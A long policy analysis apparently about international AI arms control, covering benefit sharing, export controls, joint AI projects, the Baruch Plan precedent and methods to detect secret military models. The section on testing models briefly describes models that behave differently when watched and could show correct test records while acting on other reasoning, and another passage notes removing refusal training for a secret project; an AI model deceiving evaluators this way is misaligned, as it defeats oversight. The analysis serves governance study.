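Access probably suits states far from the frontier better than it suits China. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is about the billions of people who might otherwise miss out on AI's benefits. Their governments would value a service that they could not build, and some might well promise in return not to develop dangerous military models. Most states that joined the NPT were in a similar position. But a leader has little to fear from such states in a race, so it would need another reason to keep the service running, such as trade or an alliance.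 Dennis and colleagues also point out that benefit sharing is redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway. A state that can download a good open-weight model will not give up much for access to a slightly better one.

### Sharing only safety methods

Rivals might find it easier to share ways of making AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list work that rivals could do together, including technical safety research, preventing severe misuse and helping societies adapt to advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other measures against a race fail.

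Nuclear history gives this idea mixed support. An accidental detonation anywhere would threaten everyone, so experienced states have reason to teach others how to prevent one. *Keep your enemies safer* reports that the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, but at other times withheld more complex technology from states that could have used it. Sharing complex methods requires scientists to explain their know-how to one another, and they have to work together closely before they trust each other to do this without giving away secrets. Some AI safety work resembles the basic nuclear technology. For example, a developer can write down a test for whether a model helps with bioweapons and hand it over, though the questions in it may be sensitive. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is more like the complex technology,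 because the method depends on how the developer builds the model.

Safety research could also help a different kind of agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. Their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the deal could overtake the other. In the paper's main example, the pause can last 18.9 months. If each country verifies that the other is matching its safety research, it can last 25.5 months, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. These durations depend on assumed payoffs, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

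Safety methods, though, are a weak incentive for restraint. The leader wants the laggard to avoid accidents, since they would harm the leader too. It would therefore be reluctant to withhold safety help as a punishment, and the laggard knows this. Sharing safety methods could also lead to risk compensation, with both states using more powerful systems because they seem safer. Sharing is probably still worthwhile despite these limits.

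### A leader with no limits

In the model, the bargain restrains only the laggard, which suffers the consequences of losing while the leader continues towards the breakthrough. For cyber models, the bargain would mean that China stopped building systems that can break into American networks while the NSA kept its own. A Chinese government would be unlikely to accept that in exchange for civilian technology.

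The laggard would also have to trust the leader after the race was over. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives an example with the roles reversed, in which China promises to let Western states develop their own advanced systems if it wins. The paper finds no easy way to stop China from breaking this promise. It proposes building technical limits into the system and letting others check that they are there. Rivals would have to cooperate on those limits well before anyone won.

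The best reply is to add limits on the leader. The NPT does this on paper, since Article VI commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. But it sets no deadline, and more than half a century later all five of the original nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. Gan's pause is more even-handed, because both countries stop. A narrower deal might also work. Both countries would give up one kind of model, such as one built to attack nuclear command systems, and the leader would share some civilian technology to make up for its advantage elsewhere.

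### Export controls

The United States is currently restricting technology instead of sharing it, as the tighter chip limits of November 2026 show. One argument for such controls comes from Gan's model, in which a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring the follower from cheating then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Selling chips to a rival could therefore make a joint pause harder to keep.

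Export controls also give a government something to trade. Stafford and Trager count lifting them as a form of technology sharing, and add that stopping technology from spreading freely preserves its value as a reward. Nuclear suppliers combined help and refusal in this way after 1974. The United States could similarly offer to sell China certain chips in return for a specific limit on military models.

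That offer becomes less valuable as China learns to make its own chips, which the export controls encourage it to do. The United States could also easily reverse it. After the US withdrawal from the Iran deal, the Chinese government might suspect that the next president would stop the sales, so it might want large deliveries early on. The United States would want to sell a few chips at a time, with proof of what they were running.

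## Would a joint international project replace secret military ones?

A government that gets its technology from a rival can lose access to it if the rival changes its mind. In a joint project, several states would own and govern one AI programme, so each would have votes, and perhaps part of the model itself, that the others could not easily take away. Joining could reduce a military's fear of being left behind, which is one of the main reasons for starting a secret project. But a shared model gives no owner an advantage over the others, so a military that wants one would still have a reason to build its own.

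Proposals for a joint project differ mainly in who may join, who holds the model's weights, whether armed forces may use the model, and whether anyone else may build a rival.

### An open research centre

The usual example of shared science is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Its members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone, and they keep their own laboratories. A similar centre for AI would train large models and study their safety, but it would not stop companies or armed forces from training their own.

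CERN did not replace any military programme. Britain had tested an atomic bomb two years before CERN was founded, and France, another founding member, tested one in 1960. Both countries could belong to CERN and build nuclear weapons, because membership put no limits on national programmes and CERN's particle physics was of little use in a weapon.

An AI centre's work would be much more useful to armies. If the centre published its model's weights, any army could download the model and retrain it for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Publishing the weights would therefore make military work far cheaper elsewhere, even if the centre banned such work on its own premises.

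A group of states could keep the weights to themselves instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "AI bridge powers", capable states other than the United States and China, could produce frontier models together and need to do so to protect their sovereignty. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the plan, which has the same title, says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. That overstates the available talent, since it seems to include people who left for American companies years ago.

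Such a project might appeal to a European defence ministry that now buys from Google, because no American president could switch it off. But it would add another frontier developer to the race, and extra teams usually make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### A single lawful developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that, unlike CERN, would have a legal monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Member governments would require cloud computing companies to block anyone else's training runs above the limit, and would restrict exports of AI chips to states that stayed outside or broke the rules.

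Inside MAGIC, researchers would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection. They would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would stop if they failed. Any state could join the treaty and share the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, but only selected researchers would see the most sensitive work.

The proposal has no section on military use, but if MAGIC were the only lawful developer, armies could not lawfully train frontier models either. No existing law goes that far. Only MAGIC could lawfully have trained DeepSeek-V3, which used nearly three times the compute limit for other developers.

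The ban would still miss the military models that need the least compute to train. Retraining V3 into R1 probably took well under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so an army could retrain any model it already had in the same way. Cloud companies also can't block a training run in a data centre that the army owns. The retrained models would become outdated as MAGIC advanced, but this would give armed forces a growing reason to steal MAGIC's weights.

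Hausenloy and colleagues do not consider whether states would accept any of this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries might start with national bans and turn them into a treaty.

### A coalition led by the United States

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a more detailed plan with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. The members would hire one or more companies to build the models, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

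The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15%, so the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to reach the two-thirds vote threshold. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that no country could use them alone. Every founder's leaders could also shut down the data centres.

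Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap remote access, trade in AI products and a share of the profits. Other countries outside the project would lose all AI-related trade.

This would give the Dutch or Japanese armed forces influence over a model that their countries would struggle to build alone. The Pentagon would gain less. If the allies refused to deploy a military version, the Pentagon would be in much the same position as it was with Anthropic, except that it could not replace its allies as easily as a supplier. It might then want its own model. Forethought's draft treaty would often allow one, because members need approval only for training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, over 300 times what V3 took. The oversight required for larger runs is meant to check that the model cannot automate much AI research,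 but it does not check whether the model can attack a power grid.

The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes it as a success. It reached global coverage in five years and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

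Intelsat gave its members satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to its inventions and technical data. But the US government kept its most sensitive technology out of the organisation. American arms-export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from military satellites, and the US military was happy to use a civilian network for ordinary messages but wanted separate arrangements for classified ones. Armed forces therefore built their own secret systems alongside the joint one.

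A satellite programme can be divided in this way because classified and civilian satellites are separate machines. With AI, the trained model is both the most valuable part of the civilian project and the best starting point for a military one. A member that shared the model fully could not keep the military benefit to itself.

### A shared American and Chinese laboratory

None of these plans depends on China joining at the start. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China merge leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their government AI investment into the joint lab. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a country running 10,000 times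 fewer copies of the same model would still be far weaker.

Goldstein and Salib want both sides to gain military power at the same pace, rather than to keep the model away from armed forces. They think AI disarmament is hopeless because the same models bring enormous civilian benefits. If both sides kept pace, neither would have to fear a sudden defeat, but the world would then contain two very capable military models.

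They considered a simpler deal in which each country promises to share its best model, but rejected it because either could secretly keep a better one. Instead, they propose funding the joint laboratory so well that nobody can beat it. But a secret programme could still beat it in one area, for example by taking the laboratory's latest model and training it for a few more months on cyberattacks. Each government would know that the other could do this, so some of the old suspicion would return.

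China has been the largest source of research partners for American scientists since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). But publishing papers together is much easier than sharing a frontier model, especially while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

| Design | Members | Who holds the weights | Military use | Rival projects |
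|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-style centre | States that help to pay | Everyone, if the centre publishes them | Banned inside the centre | Allowed |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | The central facility | Not addressed | Banned above a compute limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others that buy in | The founders, in separate parts | No general ban | Members need approval above a compute limit |
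| US–China laboratory | Two | Each country gets its own version | Expected on both sides | Allowed |

### Which benefits come from the ban?

A joint project does not by itself oblige anyone to stop racing, though supporters often credit it with ending the race. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), say that MAGIC, their proposed joint project, could avoid a dangerous race "thanks to the global compute cap". Forethought likewise thinks that most of the gains come from a monopoly on AGI, along with limits on the leading country's power. A joint project would also need a ban on rival projects to have time to slow down and test a model, unless it were so far ahead that no rival could catch it.

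The ban would also make compliance easier to check. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that if every large training run outside the monopoly were illegal, inspectors would still have to find such runs but would not have to work out what they were for.

States could also agree to a ban without a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, with each checking that the other complies. States would then not have to agree on who runs a shared laboratory or who gets its profits.

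The project itself would mainly give states a reason to accept the ban. A state that gave up its own frontier models would still have a share in the project's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states not at the forefront to sign. Wasil and colleagues note that the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban already does something similar by helping its members with peaceful chemistry. A project can also pool researchers and give smaller states a vote. Neither of these benefits requires a ban, but militaries would still want an advantage.

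A joint project could make rivals give up without a ban. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest that if the United States and the EU pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop competing. But an excluded power could instead threaten war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows. This scenario shows why a coalition seeking a huge lead should offer China something before gaining that lead.

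A ban would lose most of its value if it exempted the armed forces. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue that international rules covering only civilian AI would not stop military AI races. They also found no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the American attempt in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. The original plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, came from a committee whose advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The report concluded that inspection alone would not give states security, because inspectors would argue endlessly about the intentions of any national laboratory allowed to handle uranium for peaceful purposes. It proposed an international authority that would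 control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, telling delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch had made it tougher. He wanted swift penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

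The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory to inspectors and hand over its uranium while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes what the Soviets would have got in return as little more than a promise. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls later. Under his proposal, the United States would have disarmed before it could check anyone else.

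The veto was just as hard to settle. The Soviet Union wanted it as protection because it expected the Western powers and their friends to outvote it. The Americans thought a rule was worthless if a violator could block it. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without them.

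The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their weapons work during the negotiations. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and Soviet scientists started their first nuclear reactor five days before the December vote. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and states created the much weaker IAEA in 1957.

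Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Truman believed that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, so he had little reason to offer more, and Stalin had already decided to build one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these efforts, found that radical schemes could win broad support, but that the support could be "tenuous and cynical" (from the study's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, puts more weight on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

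A joint AI project would face the same dispute about who goes first. The United States would want to inspect Chinese data centres before it handed over its best models, and China would want the models before it let inspectors in. The problem is worse than in 1946 in one way, because a government that deletes a model's weights cannot prove that it kept no copy, whereas inspectors can watch engineers take a bomb apart.

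Forethought's plan would also bring back the veto. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, and the United States could block any major decision because everyone else together would hold only 48% of the votes. If China joined, the treaty body might be able to punish China but not the United States.

### Power, theft and alliances

A single project could give whoever controls it enormous power, especially if a ban had removed its competitors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager warn that one state or a group of states might capture the institution and exclude the rest. They also suggest that the institution might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, much as a scientific agency with a warhead would have no missile to deliver it. This is not very reassuring about AI, because a model that can break into networks needs no delivery system beyond a network connection.

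Dividing control is a better reply. Several governments could each hold a key, with every key needed to start a training run, or the project could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. A leading state will also sometimes give up control over time, as the United States did in Intelsat, where it began with about 60% of the votes and accepted a cap of 40% under the permanent agreement of 1973. But keys and vulnerable data centres protect the other members only until someone copies the weights, so such a project would depend heavily on its security.

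The realistic alternative, a project under the US government alone, may also be worse. For such a project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends an expert board with binding authority and plans for dealing with "internal power grabs". But a president would probably find it easier to bypass a domestic board than eight foreign governments that hold parts of the model.

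A single joint project would also be an obvious target for spies. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading out of a multinational project, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that major secrets can be kept, and give the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project at Los Alamos with the British team, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

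A joint project's security is more fairly compared with that of today's companies, each of which has valuable weights to protect. One well-funded facility might guard a single set better than several companies guard theirs, but it would be less able to protect what its staff know. MAGIC's scientists would sign agreements not to reveal secrets or do similar work after leaving, and could be imprisoned for breaking them. But a government that wanted its scientists' help with a secret programme would be unlikely to prosecute them for giving it. Keeping researchers in separate groups would limit what each could take home, but it would also slow the safety research the project is meant to do.

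The last objection is that the project could become a military alliance's programme. Most of the nine founding countries Forethought proposes are American military allies, and China would probably see the project as another part of that alliance. Forethought admits that, compared with a UN project, its version is less likely to include China and could lead to racing or conflict. To reduce the danger, it proposes inviting China to join later, leaving Taiwan out of the founding group, and promising countries in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China would have few ways to enforce that promise.

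The founders could write a ban on military work into the charter, as CERN's did. Outsiders would then have less to fear from the project, but the members' armed forces would go on building models elsewhere. If the charter allowed military work, the members would have less need for secret programmes, but China would have a stronger reason to run its own. As a compromise, the project could supply only tools for finding and repairing flaws in a country's own networks, and release them to members and other countries in good standing on the same day. The tools could also find flaws in other countries' networks, so this would work only if everyone could make repairs before someone used the tools to attack.

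## Could a secret military model be detected?

A government that gave up a military model would want to know that its rival had done the same. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US–China dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 have no verification mechanism, so they could not provide that assurance. Under an agreement with real limits, each government would need to verify where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and what the resulting models can do.

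Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, a satellite that finds the chips cannot show what they compute. A state is also harder to catch than a company. Investigators can often get help from a company's suppliers, but when a state cheats, the chip designer, the data centre's owner and the developer may all help to hide it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for that case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

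### Where are the chips?

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones. Three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could therefore register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work technically, but they leave out the legal and political obstacles, such as the need for China to open its own chip plants to inspectors.

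Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but nobody can rule out a secret military cluster among them.

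*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. If states let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This would reveal only the chip's general location, and nobody would have to visit the site. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Current chips probably do not protect their keys well enough to stop a state from extracting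 them.

### What is visible from outside?

Satellites are good at finding large data centres, and using them requires no permission. The best clue is cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It typically needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of them is unusual.

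Data centres become harder to identify by their cooling equipment as they get smaller. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test, a computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on this study alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

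Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. But a load of 0.1 MW could belong to any of millions of mid-sized businesses. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, which a state hiding a model could block.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though clusters near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

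### What are the chips doing?

Once inspectors have access to a data centre, they can check its work much as an auditor checks accounts. The operator declares every large job. Inspectors rerun random pieces of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They then add up the chip time that the declared jobs should have taken. If the total is nearly all the chip time available, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

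Monitoring devices could make the check harder to cheat. Power meters would show whether the chips were working harder than the declared jobs required. Network taps would sample the data passing between chips. The chips themselves would provide the most detailed record if their built-in software signed a certificate for each job, showing which code and data had produced which model.

Each of these has problems. The meters are imprecise, and the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Chips with built-in checks would have to resist tampering by the state that owns them, and such features have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion. Both sides would also have to be sure that the monitoring devices were not being used to spy on them. They could agree on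 a simple, open design, take random samples apart and keep the devices off the internet.

A cheaper method would be to restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 and slow the links between groups. The data centre could still run a chatbot but would be very inefficient for training a frontier model, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

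*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one kind of secure monitoring device could be ready for existing chips within two years, but said most methods needed years of research. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were getting little or no work. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions as unfinished.

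### Who might talk?

A secret project also needs people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, not counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Inspectors could interview such people separately and compare their answers. An agreement could protect and pay those who report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings, so that a government could not quietly stop its staff from speaking. They also suggest limiting these meetings to a narrow list of topics, to protect unrelated secrets.

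Whistleblower protection would be hard to arrange inside an intelligence service. An employee who tells foreign inspectors about a classified programme would normally be committing a serious crime, so the state would have to make a legal exception and persuade staff that it would honour it. The state could also give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, which may become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. One proposed remedy is to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse such work and report it. Someone would have to remove that training before using them on a secret project, and that person might reveal the project.

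National intelligence agencies already watch other countries' programmes without their consent. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into networks. International inspectors often depend on these agencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has learned of many violations from them. A small country with weak intelligence services could also rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But outsiders may struggle to judge an accusation if the agency making it won't reveal how it knows.

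| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records and supply-chain tracking | Who owns the chips, and roughly how many are missing | Possible for new chips if manufacturers cooperate, but records of older chips have gaps |
| Satellites | Large data centres, but not their purpose | In use |
| Power-grid records | Large, steady loads | Possible with the power company's cooperation |
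| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they leave | Possible immediately, if the state allows it |
| Devices on or beside the chips | What the chips are computing | Mostly needs years of research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A project of any size, if someone talks | Possible soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | In use, with uncertain results |

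Several weak detection methods can be strong when combined. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a project, and their failures were unrelated, the project would escape all three only one time in eight. But the failures may well be related, because a small project uses fewer chips, less power and fewer people, which makes it harder to catch by every method in the table.

### A worked example

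Analysts can estimate the size of a project from the computation it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a military wants to train a new frontier model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the project needs about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 200 MW.

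If the military instead post-trains a finished civilian model, using 1% as much compute, it needs only about 1,450 chips and 2 MW of power.

| Project, completed in 100 days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Post-training with 10% of that compute | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Post-training with 5% | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| Post-training with 1% | 1,450 | 2 MW |

A new frontier run is much easier to detect than a military alteration of a permitted civilian model. The new run draws 20 times as much power as the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Using fewer chips for longer would not help much to hide it, because the run would take about five and a half years on 10 MW and the model would be obsolete by then. The 1% alteration draws a fifth of the satellite limit. It may not need a separate site, because it would use only 1% of the chips in a civilian data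 centre large enough to train the original model. Inspectors who could account for 95% of that data centre's work would still not know what more than 7,000 chips were doing.

Even the larger project could escape a check based on chip records alone. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for almost seven such runs, if one country held them all and they were as powerful as those in the example.

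More efficient training methods would make both projects harder to detect. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a tenth, the new model would need 14,500 chips and 20 MW, and the 1% alteration would need 145 chips and 0.2 MW. If the compute requirement halved every year, the power needed to train a new model of this standard would fall to the 10 MW limit in a little over four years. More efficient chips would reduce the power further. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its compute limit, and each reduction would bring more sites, including smaller ones, under inspection.

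Alterations would be easier to detect if post-training took a larger share of compute. If the alteration in the example took one-twentieth of the original compute, as DeepSeek's R1 did, it would draw about 10 MW, which is at the limit of what satellites can detect. At half the original compute, it would need 72,000 chips and 100 MW. These figures assume the military wants to teach the model difficult new skills. Weakening its refusals would usually take much less compute, so some alterations would stay small even if companies used far more compute for post-training.

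Limits on the connections between chips would leave the same gap. A single group of 128 chips would take about three years to complete the alteration that uses 1% of the original compute, which is probably too slow to be useful. An alteration that uses 0.01% would take 11 days.

One way to close the gap is to set a very low limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. At the speed in the example, 29 chips could reach the post-training limit in 100 days. Inspectors would have to cover universities, small firms and many ordinary server rooms, and nobody has shown that they could find undeclared clusters this small.

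Another option, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to keep a model's weights inside one secure data centre and watch that site closely. The proposal is meant for monitoring how people use a model, but it would also stop a military from taking a copy away to retrain. It can't help with open-weight models.

### Finding it in time

Evidence of a secret advance is most useful while the other country can still respond. In Gan's model of a joint pause, the time left to respond shrinks as stocks of chips grow, and the agreement stops being worth keeping once the leading country would have less than about 6.9 months to respond. If the cost of monitoring halves, the pause can last 31.8 months instead of 18.9. If it doubles, the two countries have no reason to start one. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that research into cheaper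 inspection could extend an agreement.

A new frontier project would probably be detectable for longer than its 100 days of training, since the state would first have to collect the chips and prepare a site with enough power. Altering an existing model can take much less time. DeepSeek's main runs for R1 took less than 12 days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss a similar run. Only continuous monitoring or an insider would be likely to catch it.

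### Testing a model without taking it

Finding the chips does not show what a model can do. A state could let foreign experts test its model, but it would not want them to copy the weights, and the experts would not want to reveal every test question in advance.

Confidential computing could protect both sides' secrets. The state supplies the encrypted model and the inspectors supply encrypted tests. A protected area of the chip runs a program that both have approved and releases only the result, which could be just "pass" or "fail". The chip then signs the result to show that the approved program produced it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

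That pilot is encouraging, but the participants were cooperating, and a hostile state would try much harder to break the protection. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security technologies of this general kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. A safer arrangement might be a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, so they could trust the result. The state would control the building's outside connections and search people as they left, so it could be confident the weights stayed inside. Nobody has yet built such a centre for rival states.

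Inspectors would also have to know that they were testing the right model, since a state could submit a harmless version and use another. Signed certificates could show that the tested model was the one the state had trained or was running, provided that the chips recorded all their work. But neither the test nor the certificates would reveal a second model on a cluster of undeclared chips.

Tests may also mislead. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so, but a failure may only mean that the model had poor instructions or tools. Some models behave differently when watched. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares them to malicious software that stays inactive until it reaches a real target. A military model could produce correct records of every step in a test, then act on different reasoning in a crisis.

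### Inspectors on secret sites

A state that is obeying an agreement may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Inspectors checking that an intelligence agency's computers aren't training a forbidden model might also learn how much computing power the agency has, when it is busiest and where an enemy should strike to disable it. An inspection has to reveal enough to build trust without revealing so much that it makes the state less safe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, think this problem is the main reason arms control is rare.

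The problem is worse when armed forces use a technology widely. Hickey draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that technologies are hardest to monitor when they are built into many systems and their civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart. General-purpose models have both features. If a military uses the same cluster to train models, plan operations and analyse intercepted messages, an inspector can hardly check the training without coming close to the other work.

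Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could enter the clusters without seeing the military computers. Host officials could accompany inspectors everywhere, as they do in nuclear inspections, and monitoring devices could report only whether a site had stayed within its limit. At a site too sensitive for these measures, inspectors could confirm that the chips were switched off, but an agency that depends on those chips every day would refuse.

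States might therefore ask for a small allowance of chips that nobody inspects. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Exempting smaller projects would make the agreement easier to accept, but it would also leave a state enough uninspected chips to make the 1% alteration in the example. The state could then use the same chips to keep its secrets and to retrain a model.

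### Telling a military model from a civilian one

Inspectors could often verify older arms control agreements by measuring something physical. Under a 1987 missile treaty, they used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked much the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that no equivalent measurement exists for military AI. A file of weights has no visible feature that shows whether the model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

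Hickey looks for differences between civilian and military models at each stage of a model's life cycle and finds no reliable ones. Data, algorithms and chips serve both purposes, though he thinks computing power is the most promising of the three to monitor. Finished models are cheap to convert from civilian to military use. Use in the field may be the clearest sign, but it appears only after the military has the model.

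Inspectors could test whether a model has a dangerous skill without considering its purpose. This would work for a ban on all models that can break into well-defended networks, but not for a rule that allowed such models for defence, because a model that finds flaws for a company to repair would get the same score as one that finds them for an army to exploit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is meant for approved defenders, but it would look dangerous in any properly run test. Whether it is used lawfully depends on who has access to it and what they do with it, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a test score.

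According to Help Net Security's summary of their paper, Fujimoto and Benz first recommend that states agree on what to share. The agreement would cover weights, code, training data and logs, with protections so that no country had to hand over everything. States could also monitor the computing power each uses for military AI, somewhat as inspectors monitor nuclear material, and leave civilian computing alone.

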